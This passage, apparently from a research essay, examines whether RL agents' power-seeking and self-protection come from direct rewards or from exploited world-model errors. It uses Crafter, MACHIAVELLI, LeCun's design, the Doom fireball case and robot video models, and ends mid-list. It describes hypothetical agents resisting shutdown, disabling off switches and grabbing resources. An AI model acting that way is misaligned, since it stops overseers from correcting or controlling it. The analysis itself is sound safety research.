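Crafter is a simpler game inspired by Minecraft. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, defines 22 achievements, each of which gives the agent a reward of 1 the first time it occurs in an episode. Thirteen are for collecting materials or water or for making tools. The others include eating, placing objects, defeating monsters and waking up after sleep. The agent also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one regained. It dies when its health reaches zero, with no further penalty. *CrafterDojo* (2025) uses the same rules.

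In Crafter, an agent can plant a sapling, wait for it to grow and eat the fruit. An observer might take planting as a sign that an agent is securing a future food supply. Hafner's records of the share of training episodes in which each agent completed each stage suggest otherwise:

| Agent | Collects sapling | Plants it | Eats grown plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 50.2% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
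| Novelty bonus only | 34.1% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| PPO, with task reward | 66.7% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| DreamerV2, with task reward | 86.6% | 84.4% | 0.1% |
| Rainbow, with task reward | 97.4% | 94.2% | 0.0% |

The agents with the task reward planted saplings more often than the others but almost never ate what they grew, so they can't have learned to plant from the benefits of the food. Collecting a sapling and planting it each earn a reward of 1, which is enough to explain the planting.

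After 50 times as much training, a DreamerV2 agent hid from zombies at night in caves, some of which it dug itself and closed with stones. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them from monsters and ate the fruit. These behaviours are much more like instrumental subgoals than the earlier planting was, because placing a stone earns a reward only once per episode and no achievement involves a shelter.

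It is less clear what the shelters were instrumental to. A shelter helps an agent sleep safely, and waking up is an achievement. It also prevents the loss of health points, which would directly lower the reward, and keeps the agent alive to reach other achievements. The health term is small, since a player has at most nine health points and dying from full health lowers the reward by 0.9, less than a single achievement adds. Retraining without this term would show whether the agent still builds shelters for the sake of the achievements alone.

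### Power in text games

The tasks so far reward a short list of items, but in a story with many goals, it is harder to tell whether the reward covers power. MACHIAVELLI is a set of 134 text games in which the player chooses between written actions. Its scenes are labelled for four kinds of power: physical, economic, social, and influence over other characters' well-being. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate agent to earn points in each of ten games and compared the results with random play.

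| Agent | Share of available points | Total power (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 164 |
| Trained on points, with a penalty for harmful or power-seeking actions | 27.7% | 106 |
| Language model (LLaMA 2), not trained on the games | 12.8% | 101 |

The agents trained to earn points gained much more power than random players. That would be expected if the games awarded points for gaining power, as a story about a business might for taking over a rival company. An experimenter would have to read each game's list of achievements and separate those that consist of gaining money or status from the rest before describing such an agent as power-seeking for instrumental reasons.

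The penalised agents kept 93% of the points while giving up nine-tenths of the extra power. Most of the points therefore didn't require that power, which is indirect evidence against the idea that the games reward little else. But the extra power also brought the unpenalised agents few additional points, so it may have been largely a by-product of the choices that earned points. Alternatively, the trained agents may have got further into each story. Mujtaba and colleagues add up power over a whole playthrough, so a longer one can produce a higher total. The same agents also exceeded random play on every kind of harm measured, from spying (130) to trespassing (197). Dividing each total by the number of scenes would help to test this explanation.

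### Agents with built-in drives

Some designers would reward self-protection on purpose. LeCun (2022) proposed an architecture for planning agents that act on built-in objectives instead of external rewards. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, one module computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort". One part of this module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training can't change it. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent plans its actions to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

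According to Meta AI, the intrinsic cost covers damage to the agent, breaches of hard-coded constraints and wasted energy. For a robot, LeCun also suggests a term for low energy reserves, comparable to hunger. The designer of such a robot therefore specifies the goals of avoiding damage and keeping the battery charged. If the robot picked up a spare battery hours before it needed one, it would have derived that plan from the low-energy term, not from any task. The behavior would not be evidence that a robot without that term would do the same.

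A clean shutdown damages nothing, so whether the agent would resist it depends on how the designers count costs after shutdown. Suppose the parcel robot incurs a cost of 1 after each step that leaves the parcel undelivered, and γ is 0.9. Delivering at step two costs 1. If counting stops when the robot is switched off, an immediate shutdown costs 0, and the robot prefers it to making the delivery. If the robot also counts the steps after shutdown, when it predicts the parcel will still be undelivered, the shutdown costs 10. It then has a reason to keep people away from the off switch, even though its designers never mentioned it. In LeCun's design, the designers would specify self-protection against damage, but the agent would probably derive any resistance to shutdown from its task costs.

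### Auditing an environment

Experimenters can find most of these problems before training. They start by listing every event that changes the reward or ends an episode, including successes and time limits. It helps to play the game as well as read the code. When Hafner and colleagues tested their Minecraft environment by hand, they found that the original version ended the episode when the player broke diamond ore, so many successful players never picked up the diamond or received its reward.

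The next step is to calculate what an agent would earn if it did nothing except survive, and what it would earn if it did nothing except gather resources. These totals show how much of a trained agent's score could come from direct rewards:

| Task | Only survives | Only gathers and makes tools | Behaviour without a direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-v1 | About 5,000 | No resources to gather | Walking for longer once the survival bonus is removed |
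| Minecraft | About 0 | Up to 11 of 12 | Collecting second and later copies of an item |
| Crafter | About 3, for drinking, eating and waking | Up to 13 of 22, plus any objects placed on the way | Building shelters, repeated planting |

A resource that appears in the reward isn't useless for research, but the experimenters have to look at behaviour the reward doesn't cover.

The last step is to make endings neutral and retrain the agents. If the reward includes a constant c per step, the experimenters can give the agent a final reward of c/(1 − γ) whenever an episode ends, which equals the discounted value of receiving c per step forever. For the parcel robot that earned 1.2 per step and never delivered, the final reward is 12. Delivering directly is then worth 21, while driving around forever and switching off are each worth 12, so the robot now delivers its parcel. It still has a reason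 to avoid being switched off before the delivery, because it would lose the 9 that the delivery is worth. The final reward removes the direct reward for survival but leaves this instrumental reason in place.

When the reward per step varies, no single final reward will work. Experimenters can instead let the simulation continue after a fall, as in the cheetah task, or hide the ending from the learning algorithm and restart the game, as Burda and colleagues did with their curiosity-driven agents. But restarting also weakens any instrumental reason to avoid death, because dying then only sets the agent back. Agents that stop protecting themselves under this rule may therefore not have been doing so for a direct reward. With a planner like DreamerV3, experimenters also have to retrain the part of the world model that predicts endings, or its imagined episodes will still stop where they used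 to.

### Real tasks that reward resources

One might object that this audit excludes the most realistic cases. Companies reward trading programs for making money, and they may well reward a warehouse robot for hours in service. If most useful tasks reward agents for gaining resources, a test environment without such rewards will look little like the settings where people use these agents.

Agents rewarded directly for gaining resources or surviving can still be dangerous. A trading agent that pursues profit by harmful means is no safer because its designers asked for profit, and a robot rewarded for hours in service may resist shutdown as strongly as one that worked out for itself that staying on helps it reach its goal. Safety evaluations should include such tasks. But because these agents would be following their reward, their behaviour isn't evidence that they worked out the subgoal themselves,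 and it doesn't predict what an agent would do with a reward that leaves the resource out. Changing the reward might fix the trading agent, but it might not help if an agent sought money because it was useful for nearly any goal the designers could choose.

Even in a realistic task, the reward rarely covers every resource. Because a trading agent is rewarded for profit, its profits can't show whether it derives subgoals. If it also rented extra computers or interfered with its own off switch, and the audit found no direct reward for either, that behavior would need explaining. The experimenters would still need to check whether the extra computers improved its trading or the agent only predicted that they would.

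## How planners exploit errors in a learned world model

A trading agent might rent extra computers only because its world model wrongly predicts that they will improve its trading. An audit of the reward would find nothing, since the agent gets no reward for renting computers. This is model exploitation, where an agent chooses behaviour because its world model overestimates how well it will work. Even a fairly accurate model can be exploited, because a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and a high prediction is often partly due to model error.

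### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

Suppose the parcel robot compares several plans that are all really worth 8.1. Its world model predicts each plan's value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a plan picked at random, the prediction would be right on average. But the robot picks the plan with the highest prediction, which here is the one with the largest positive error.

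| Plans compared | Average error of the best-looking plan | Its predicted value | Its real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 10 | +1.5 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| 100 | +2.5 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | +3.2 | 11.3 | 8.1 |

A more thorough search therefore widens the gap between prediction and result, though slowly. The robot in this example loses no reward, because all the plans are equally good. It loses reward when it chooses an overrated plan over a better one.

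Suppose the direct route never fails and the model correctly values it at 9.0. There are also many ways to fetch and use a battery, each worth 8.1, and the model's errors in predicting their values have a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten such plans, the chance that at least one looks better than going direct is about 31%. With 100 it is about 97%. The robot will then almost certainly fetch a battery, even though the model has no bias towards batteries, because only one of the 100 plans has to be overrated by enough to beat the direct route.

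In practice, a model's errors on different plans are rarely independent. If it overestimates what a battery can do, it overestimates every plan that includes one. When a hundred plans share the same error, searching through all of them finds no larger an error than evaluating one. But the planner also can't detect the error by comparing more battery plans, because they all share it.

Errors also tend to be largest where the model has the least data. If the prediction errors for 100 familiar plans have a standard deviation of 0.2, the best-looking plan seems about 0.5 better than it is. For 100 unfamiliar plans with a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate is about 2.5. A planner that maximises predicted value will therefore favour unfamiliar plans, including plans that use tools it has hardly ever held. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recounts that researchers were describing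 policies as "exploiting" such uncertain regions by 2018. An agent that trains only inside a model doesn't get the correction that acting in the real environment would soon provide when a plan failed.

### Errors that grow and spread

To predict many steps ahead, most world models use each prediction as the starting point for the next, so early mistakes affect every later prediction. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, 39% of its 50-step predictions and 87% of its 200-step predictions go wrong.

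*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in a world model that predicts video of a robot at work. It compared predicted images with recordings using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, on which identical images score 0. The model scored 0.047 on predictions 128 frames long, 0.063 on 256 and 0.091 on 512. According to the paper, such errors build up because predictions feed into later predictions, and because the policy's actions become less like those in the model's training data as the policy improves. Optimisation therefore pushes the agent towards situations that the model has not learned to predict.

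Errors can also outlast the simulation that produced them. Some agents use a scheme called Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After every real step, it moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. It then makes many more updates of the same kind using steps simulated by its world model. Each estimate therefore depends on the estimate for the state that comes next.

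A learned model sometimes predicts a next state that the agent can't reach. As Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, no real experience has ever corrected the value estimate for such a state, so it could be almost anything. Suppose the parcel robot's model predicts that picking up the battery will leave the robot holding two batteries, which never happens, and the robot's value estimate for holding two batteries is 15. The simulated update then moves the value of picking up the battery towards 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, well above the 9.0 for going direct. Picking up the battery is a real action in a real state, so this false value affects the robot's choices even when it isn't consulting the model. Real trips bring that value back down, but each new round of simulated updates pushes it up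 again.

Aminmansour and colleagues propose simulating backwards instead. Their agent starts from a state it has visited, predicts which states and actions could have led there, and updates their values using the value of the visited state. In an environment designed to provoke the problem, three existing versions of Dyna failed when the model was imperfect, but the new version did not. They found the same pattern in three standard test environments.

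### Two errors that look like power-seeking

A planner may take a resource it doesn't need because its model overestimates the value of the resource or underestimates that of the alternative. The parcel robot can make either mistake. In both cases below, the direct route never fails, so the battery is useless.

The model can overrate the battery by predicting that a delivery made with it will earn 20 instead of 10, perhaps because it predicts that two parcels will arrive. It can also underrate the direct route, wrongly predicting that the route fails 40% of the time, as described earlier.

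| Error | Direct route, predicted | Direct route, real | Detour, predicted | Detour, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated battery | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 | 8.1 |
| Underrated direct route | 5.4 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Either error makes the robot take the detour and lose 0.9 per delivery. In both cases the battery is an instrumental subgoal, because the robot fetches it for the sake of the delivery and would leave it behind if its predictions changed. But the battery isn't actually useful. Such a robot shows that planners pursue what they predict to be useful, but it doesn't show that batteries are useful for deliveries or for a wide range of goals. It may still be dangerous, since a false forecast can lead a planner to take over equipment.

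Comparing predicted with actual reward would reveal an overrated battery but not an underrated direct route. The robot that overrates the battery predicts 16.2 and gets 8.1, so the error shows up on its first delivery. If the robot retrains the model on its own experience, the error should soon disappear. The robot that underrates the direct route predicts 8.1 for the detour and gets exactly that, so its mistake can last indefinitely.

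A planner that keeps learning from its own actions therefore tends to correct its overestimates and keep its underestimates. Correcting the overestimates can take a while, because after the planner corrects one overrated plan, its search may find another. A planner with a fixed model, trained once on recorded data, keeps both kinds of error.

Two kinds of world-model error can give a robot a reason to resist shutdown. If operators routinely restart the robot after a minute but its model predicts that it will stay off forever, it undervalues complying and may resist. If its model wrongly predicts that disabling the off switch will speed up deliveries, it overvalues controlling the switch. A robot with accurate predictions would not have the same reason to interfere in either case.

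### When a model reverses the ranking of policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a formal definition that covers both errors. As before, J(π, M) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in world M, M_env is the real environment and M̂ is the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π, M_env) > J(π′, M_env) and J(π′, M̂) > J(π, M̂)

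π is better in reality, but π′ looks better in the model. Suppose π is the direct route and π′ is the detour. In reality, the direct route is worth 9.0 and the detour 8.1. If the model overrates the battery, the detour appears to be worth 16.2 and the direct route 9.0. If the model instead underrates the direct route, the detour appears to be worth 8.1 and the direct route 5.4.

The definition depends on how the model ranks routes, not on how accurate its values are. A model that doubled the value of every route would be badly wrong but harmless, because it would still rank the direct route, at 18.0, above the detour, at 16.2. A much more accurate model could rank two nearly equal routes in the wrong order.

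The main theorem shows that such reversals are almost inevitable when the set of policies contains some policy together with every slight variation in its action probabilities. The model then reverses at least one pair of policies, unless its ranking of all the policies exactly matches the true one or all policies are equally good, either in reality or in the model.

The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in reality but lowers it in the model, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. The model avoids such errors only if the same changes raise value in the model and in reality, for every slight variation of the policy. But a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so if this condition holds in a small region, it holds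 for all policies. The model then ranks every policy correctly.

The theorem rules out a coarse model that treats some policies as equally good when they aren't, but never prefers the worse of two. It also holds if the agent considers only policies close to the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, so restricting a planner to sensible behaviour doesn't help.

When a planner chooses from a short list of fixed plans, whether it exploits a model error depends on the case. For example, the parcel robot may have only its two routes to choose from, and its model may put the direct route's reliability at 95% instead of the true 100%. The model then values that route at 8.55 and still ranks it above the detour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no simple condition that guarantees safety for finite lists and leaves the question open.

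### Redescribing a wrong model as a wrong reward

The same work proves that a policy reversal caused by a wrong model could also have come from a wrong reward. Let π be the better policy and π′ the one that scores higher under the wrong model. For each state and action, count how often each policy takes that action in that state in the real environment, discounting later visits. Define a reward R′ as the count for π′ minus the count for π. An agent that predicts the real environment perfectly but receives R′ will prefer π′ to π, because R′ is positive for the actions π′ takes more often in a given state and negative for those π takes more often.

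For the parcel robot, R′ is positive for picking up the battery and negative for setting out without it. In the same environment, a robot with a false belief about its route can therefore make the same choice as one rewarded for batteries. This generalizes the earlier problem, in which an observer who assumes the mistaken robot's beliefs are accurate will conclude that it values batteries.

R′ reproduces the mistaken robot's preference between those two policies, but not necessarily the rest of its behaviour, and it may stop matching even that preference if the environment changes or someone corrects the model. Conversely, some directly rewarded behaviour can't be explained by a faulty world model. Suppose one reward gives an agent 1 for pressing a left button and another gives it 1 for pressing a right button, whatever state it is in. Swapping these rewards reverses the agent's preference,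 but no error about what the buttons lead to could do so, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens next.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Many reversals are trivial. A model that confuses two policies worth 8.1000 and 8.1001 does no harm. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore introduces a tolerance ε, and counts a reversal only if π is better by more than ε in reality and π′ is better by more than ε in the model. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

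H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the model's largest one-step error across all states and actions. The error for a given state and action is the amount of probability that would have to move between next states for the predicted distribution to match the true one.

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the formula gives (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. For a tolerance of 1 it simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

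| Worst one-step error δ | Safe effective horizon | Largest safe discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps | 0.969 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.990 |

A hundredfold improvement in the model thus extends the safe horizon only about tenfold. Nan Jiang and others had similarly found in 2015 that agents with little data should plan over a shorter horizon.

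Practical agents look much further ahead than the formula allows. DreamerV3, the agent that found diamonds in Minecraft, has a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If its rewards lay between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 would require a worst-case error of at most about one in 110,000. Even a tolerance of 33, a tenth of the most it could earn, would require an error of at most about one in 3,000.

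Such a standard is hard to meet because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried. A low average error on test data is weak evidence that δ is small. If the model is completely wrong about a single action in a single state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, or two steps when the tolerance ε is 1.

The formula guarantees safety only up to the horizon it gives, but a planner that looks further ahead may still do well, as DreamerV3 did. No formula that allowed a longer horizon would hold for every environment, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* constructs a case that reaches the limit exactly. The results also assume finitely many states and actions, and have not yet been extended to continuous or partially observed environments.

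### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

The best-known example of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stay put. A game lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute. The task counts as solved if an agent survives for more than 750 steps on average over 100 games. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their agent as follows:

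1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 games.
2. A neural network learned to compress each image from these games into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. This was the world model.
4. An evolutionary search adjusted a simple controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible inside the world model.
5. The finished controller played the real game, in which it had never trained.

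In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the model from firing any fireballs during some games. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved to make it disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller received the world model's internal memory as part of its input. The search could therefore find movements that steered this memory into states without fireballs. Movement has no such effect on the monsters in the real game.

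To make this harder, they raised the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it samples the next image. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The figures are average survival times in steps, with standard deviations.

| Temperature | In the world model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
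| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived for almost the full 2,100 steps in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the high score in the model to a lack of randomness, not to the fireball trick. At this temperature the model was almost deterministic and never produced the situations in which monsters fire, whatever the controller did. Nearly every controller would have scored close to the maximum, so the evolutionary search had almost no differences in score to select on. In the terms of the 2026 theory, the model was close to trivial because it hardly distinguished between policies.

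The fireball trick was different because it depended on the controller's behaviour. Only some movements prevented fireballs in the model, so the search could favour those movements and exploit the error.

At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model. The added randomness made the model's fireballs less predictable than the game's and sometimes killed the player for no reason, so the game was easier for a controller that could cope with the model. The controller averaged 1,092 steps in the game, beating the previous best reported score of 820. Raising the temperature to 1.30 lowered the average but also reduced the variation. Finding the best temperature required testing in the real game.

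Another detail of the setup may have made survival too easy in the model. A game ended only when the predicted chance that the player had died exceeded 50%, a rule that Ha and Schmidhuber found more stable than sampling deaths at random. Under this rule, a player facing a 20% chance of death at each of ten steps would always survive, when it should survive all ten only about 11% of the time.

The agent's self-preservation is not evidence for or against instrumental convergence, because survival was the whole task. The scenario has no explicit rewards, so Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used the number of steps survived as the reward, as they explain in *World Models*, a longer account of the experiment. Putting out fireballs was a means to survival. Someone who watched only the model would have seen an agent disarming its opponents to protect itself, which it could not do in the real game.

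### Robots trained inside video models

By 2026, roboticists were training policies inside world models that generate realistic video from several camera views. This could greatly reduce wear on real robots, but the models often show a robot succeeding where a real one would fail. Roboticists call such mismatches hallucinations.

Part of the cause is the training data, which people usually collect by guiding a robot through a task successfully, so the model sees few failures. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) instead let a robot play by itself for up to eight hours at a time, with a vision-language model suggesting things to do. They compared world models trained on six hours of either human demonstrations or robot play. On clips of successful actions, the two were about equally accurate, with LPIPS scores (lower is better) of 0.084 for the model trained on demonstrations and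 0.082 for the one trained on play. On clips of missed grasps, the scores were 0.080 and 0.066. The model trained on demonstrations was mainly worse at predicting failure, and this kind of error can make a planner rate a bad plan highly.

Yin and colleagues then tried to improve robot policies trained on ten or fewer demonstrations by running reinforcement learning inside each kind of model. In the model trained on demonstrations, learning became unstable because the policy exploited failures that the model wrongly predicted to be successes, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Training in the model trained on play raised real success by up to 65%, a gain they state once relative to the original policy and once relative to training in the other model. They measured each success rate over 20 trials on the robot.

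Better data didn't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues found that policies trained too long could overfit to a world model, improving in the model while getting worse in reality. They recommend stopping training early, based on real trials, or keeping the policy close to the original one. But they report that several policies learned nonsensical actions that earned high rewards in the model and still worked well on the real robot. They suggest that these policies misbehaved only in imagined situations that never came up in practice. So evidence that an agent exploited its model during training isn't enough to explain what it does afterwards.

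Jiang and colleagues trained vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained the policies in a world model of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and tested them in LIBERO itself. During training, success in the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the researchers collected new data with the improved policy and updated the world model.

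Their comparisons suggest that the source of the data mattered more than the amount. Across two groups of tasks, policies averaged 75.8% success with a world model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy. Adding 1,000 more recordings of that policy raised the average to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. One would expect this if training leads a policy into situations that the original data didn't cover.

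Jiang and colleagues also started some imagined episodes near a critical moment, such as just before the robot usually fails, so that the model had fewer steps in which to make errors. Removing this change lowered average success from 82.5% to 79.7%. A follow-up, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), divided long tasks into stages and trained on short imagined episodes from the start of each stage. Success on a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30% to 75%. *WoVR+* also redesigned the world model and the way the policy explores, so shorter episodes may explain only part of the gain.

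Another approach is to keep the faulty predictions but trust them less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to give each eight-frame piece of imagined video a hallucination score H, where a higher score means a less reliable prediction. To create examples for it, they compared predicted videos with recordings of what really happened, looking at appearance, depth, motion and image quality. During training they replaced the reward R for each piece with

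(1 − αH)R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. An imagined success thus earns less if the video that shows it looks unreliable.

The results of both methods, as average success rates, are:

| Method and test | Original policy | Rival method using a world model | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, four groups of simulated tasks | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| WoVR, Franka robot arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
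| WoVR, Piper robot arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |
| HaWMPO, three groups of simulated tasks | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |
| HaWMPO, G1 robot | 67.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |

Chen and colleagues present weaker evidence than Jiang and colleagues. They compared HaWMPO with WoVR, but in the simulated tests they ran WoVR without updating the world model during training. On the real robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the original policy. In simulation, Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group of tasks after comparing the results, which risks the same selection effect that makes planners overrate their best plan. They also report two figures for one group, 61.6% and 66.2%, and use the lower one in their average of 63.7%.

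Policies can exploit a world model's errors and still learn a good deal from it. With the same budget of 2,500 recorded episodes, WoVR reached 69.5%, while policies that practised directly in LIBERO reached 44.6%.

These studies show that training against a flawed model rewards false successes in tasks such as grasping a carrot or folding a towel, but none of them measured whether robots gathered resources. Errors may also arise outside the predicted video. In WoVR, a second network classifies whether the robot has succeeded in each imagined image, and a mistake by that network would have the same effect.

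Discounting unreliable predictions also corrects only one of the two errors that look like power-seeking. It makes an overrated battery less attractive if the planner detects that its predictions about batteries are unreliable, but it can lower the value of an underrated alternative even further. Suppose the parcel robot correctly predicts that the direct route never fails, but has rarely taken it, so the prediction gets a hallucination score of 0.5. With α = 1, the value of the direct route falls from 9.0 to 4.5. The familiar detour to fetch a battery keeps its value of 8.1, so the robot now fetches a battery it doesn't need, even though it predicted both routes correctly.

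## Tests that check or replace the world model

A planner that takes a resource because of a false prediction would leave it alone if its predictions were true. Experimenters can look for the false prediction, or they can correct the predictions and see whether the planner changes its plan.

### Comparing predictions with results

The simplest test changes nothing about the agent. When the planner settles on a plan, the experimenters record the return it predicts, and afterwards they subtract the return it really earns. They can do the same for the gain from the resource, which is the value of the plan that uses it minus the value of the best plan that doesn't. For the two mistaken parcel robots, whose direct routes never fail, the figures are:

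| Error | Return, predicted | Return, real | Gap | Gain, predicted | Gain, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated battery | 16.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.2 | −0.9 | 8.1 |
| Underrated direct route | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 2.7 | −0.9 | 3.6 |

The gain reveals both errors, but measuring the real gain requires running the direct route, which neither robot ever takes. Records of the robots' own trips contain only the returns, which reveal only the overrated battery.

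A gap also doesn't prove that the error changed the decision. If the battery is useful and the detour really is better by 2.7, a model that overrates the detour by 1 produces a gap, but the robot would have fetched the battery with an accurate model too. Some gap is normal even with an unbiased model, because planners pick the plans with the highest predictions, which tend to be overestimates.

The test does reveal gross errors. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of planner on learned models of five simulated systems and on the simulator itself, then compared expected with obtained reward. The planner rarely overestimated its reward with the simulator, but often did with the learned models. For a humanoid, it overestimated at almost every step, because it had found movements that made the body float in mid-air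 in the learned model. In a task that required getting a ball on a string into a cup, it sometimes planned to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. The learned model handled collisions between the ball and the cup when it predicted recorded movements, and the error appeared only when the planner searched for actions that would bypass the collision.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested a planner on swinging up a two-part pendulum and found only small differences between predicted and actual returns. They suggest that errors had little time to grow because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. They measured this on only one task, and a planner that underrates the alternatives it rejects would also show small differences.

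Another experiment by Spieler and Behnke shows how that can happen. They examined an agent that had learned, without using a planner, to make a simulated dog run. The dog ran badly, but the agent looked well calibrated on its own behaviour because its estimates of how much reward it would earn were close to what it earned. They then had the agent estimate the reward in episodes where a much stronger policy controlled the dog. These estimates were far too low and almost identical for every episode, probably because the agent had never experienced such good running.

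Measurements taken inside a world model are no substitute for tests in the real environment. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained an agent inside a learned model of a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers, then tested it in the real game. In early runs, the agent reached about 30 wins in 60 games and then repeatedly fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. No measurement inside the model, including reward and the number of deaths, tracked the collapse. In the real game, kills and deaths fell along with wins because the agent was learning to stop fighting.

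An observer could easily have taken this for a drive to survive. Kieto attributes it to the combined effect of a reward penalty for dying and a model that overestimated how much experience, a resource in the game, the heroes would earn by playing safe. Removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and a separate penalty for departing from the starting policy prevented the collapse. However, Kieto ran each version only once.

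### Running the planner on the true dynamics

A stronger test is true-dynamics substitution. The experimenters replace the learned model with the real simulator, keep the reward and the planner as they were, and count how often the agent still takes the resource. The outcomes for four parcel robots would be:

| Robot | Learned model: direct / detour | Simulator: direct / detour | Choice with the simulator |
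|---|---|---|---|
| Useful battery | 5.4 / 8.1 | 5.4 / 8.1 | Fetches the battery |
| Rewarded battery | 9.0 / 11.7 | 9.0 / 11.7 | Fetches the battery |
| Overrated battery | 9.0 / 16.2 | 9.0 / 8.1 | Goes direct |
| Underrated direct route | 5.4 / 8.1 | 9.0 / 8.1 | Goes direct |

Both mistaken robots now leave the battery behind, including the one that the prediction gap missed. If an agent stops taking the resource, model error was necessary for that behavior. If it continues, it didn't need a model error to take the resource, but it could still be doing so for a direct reward. Checking for that requires another control, such as deleting the reward or making the battery useless.

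An error in the world model can be necessary for a behaviour without being its only cause. Suppose a robot earns a stray reward of 0.5 for picking up a battery, and its model puts the reliability of the direct route at 93% when it is really 100%. The detour to the battery looks worth 8.6 and the direct route 8.37, so the robot fetches the battery. If the experimenters replace the model with the simulator, the direct route is worth 9.0 and the robot takes it. If they instead keep the faulty model and delete the stray reward, the detour falls to 8.1 and the robot again takes the direct route. Experimenters who ran only one of these tests would blame only one of the two causes. Kieto's cautious heroes may be a real case of this kind.

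Replacing the learned model with the simulator isolates the effect of model errors only if nothing else changes. Lutter and colleagues chose their planner's settings using the simulator and then kept them fixed for every learned model. If the planner relies on learned value estimates, the experimenters have to retrain those in the simulator, as they would after deleting a shaping reward. An agent like DreamerV3, which acts from a trained policy, needs a new policy trained from scratch in the simulator.

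Replacing the model sometimes makes little difference. With learned models, Lutter and colleagues' planner earned only slightly less reward than with the simulator on four of the five systems, but it failed on the humanoid. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) used the simulator as a perfect model in training and found that individual runs often did about as well with a learned model. In one of its methods, looking further ahead could hurt performance even with perfect predictions. So an agent that behaves oddly while using a learned model isn't necessarily exploiting it. These experiments measured reward, but an experimenter could count resources in the same comparison.

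Experimenters can also check the individual predictions in a plan. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes setting a physics simulator to a state the model predicted, applying the same action in the simulator and the model, and comparing the results. The predicted state may be impossible, as when the parcel robot's model predicts that the robot has two batteries. The simulator will usually compute a next state anyway, so experimenters should also check whether the plan could have reached the predicted state.

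### Finding the step that matters

A long plan can contain hundreds of small errors, most of them harmless. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, look for the ones that account for the difference between predicted and real return. Their method starts from one real episode and works as follows:

1. It chooses some of the episode's time steps and replaces what really happened there with what the world model predicts.
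2. It simulates the rest of the episode and records the new return.
3. It repeats this for many combinations of steps. Each step's score is the average change in return from replacing it, weighted so that the scores of all the steps add up to the total gap.
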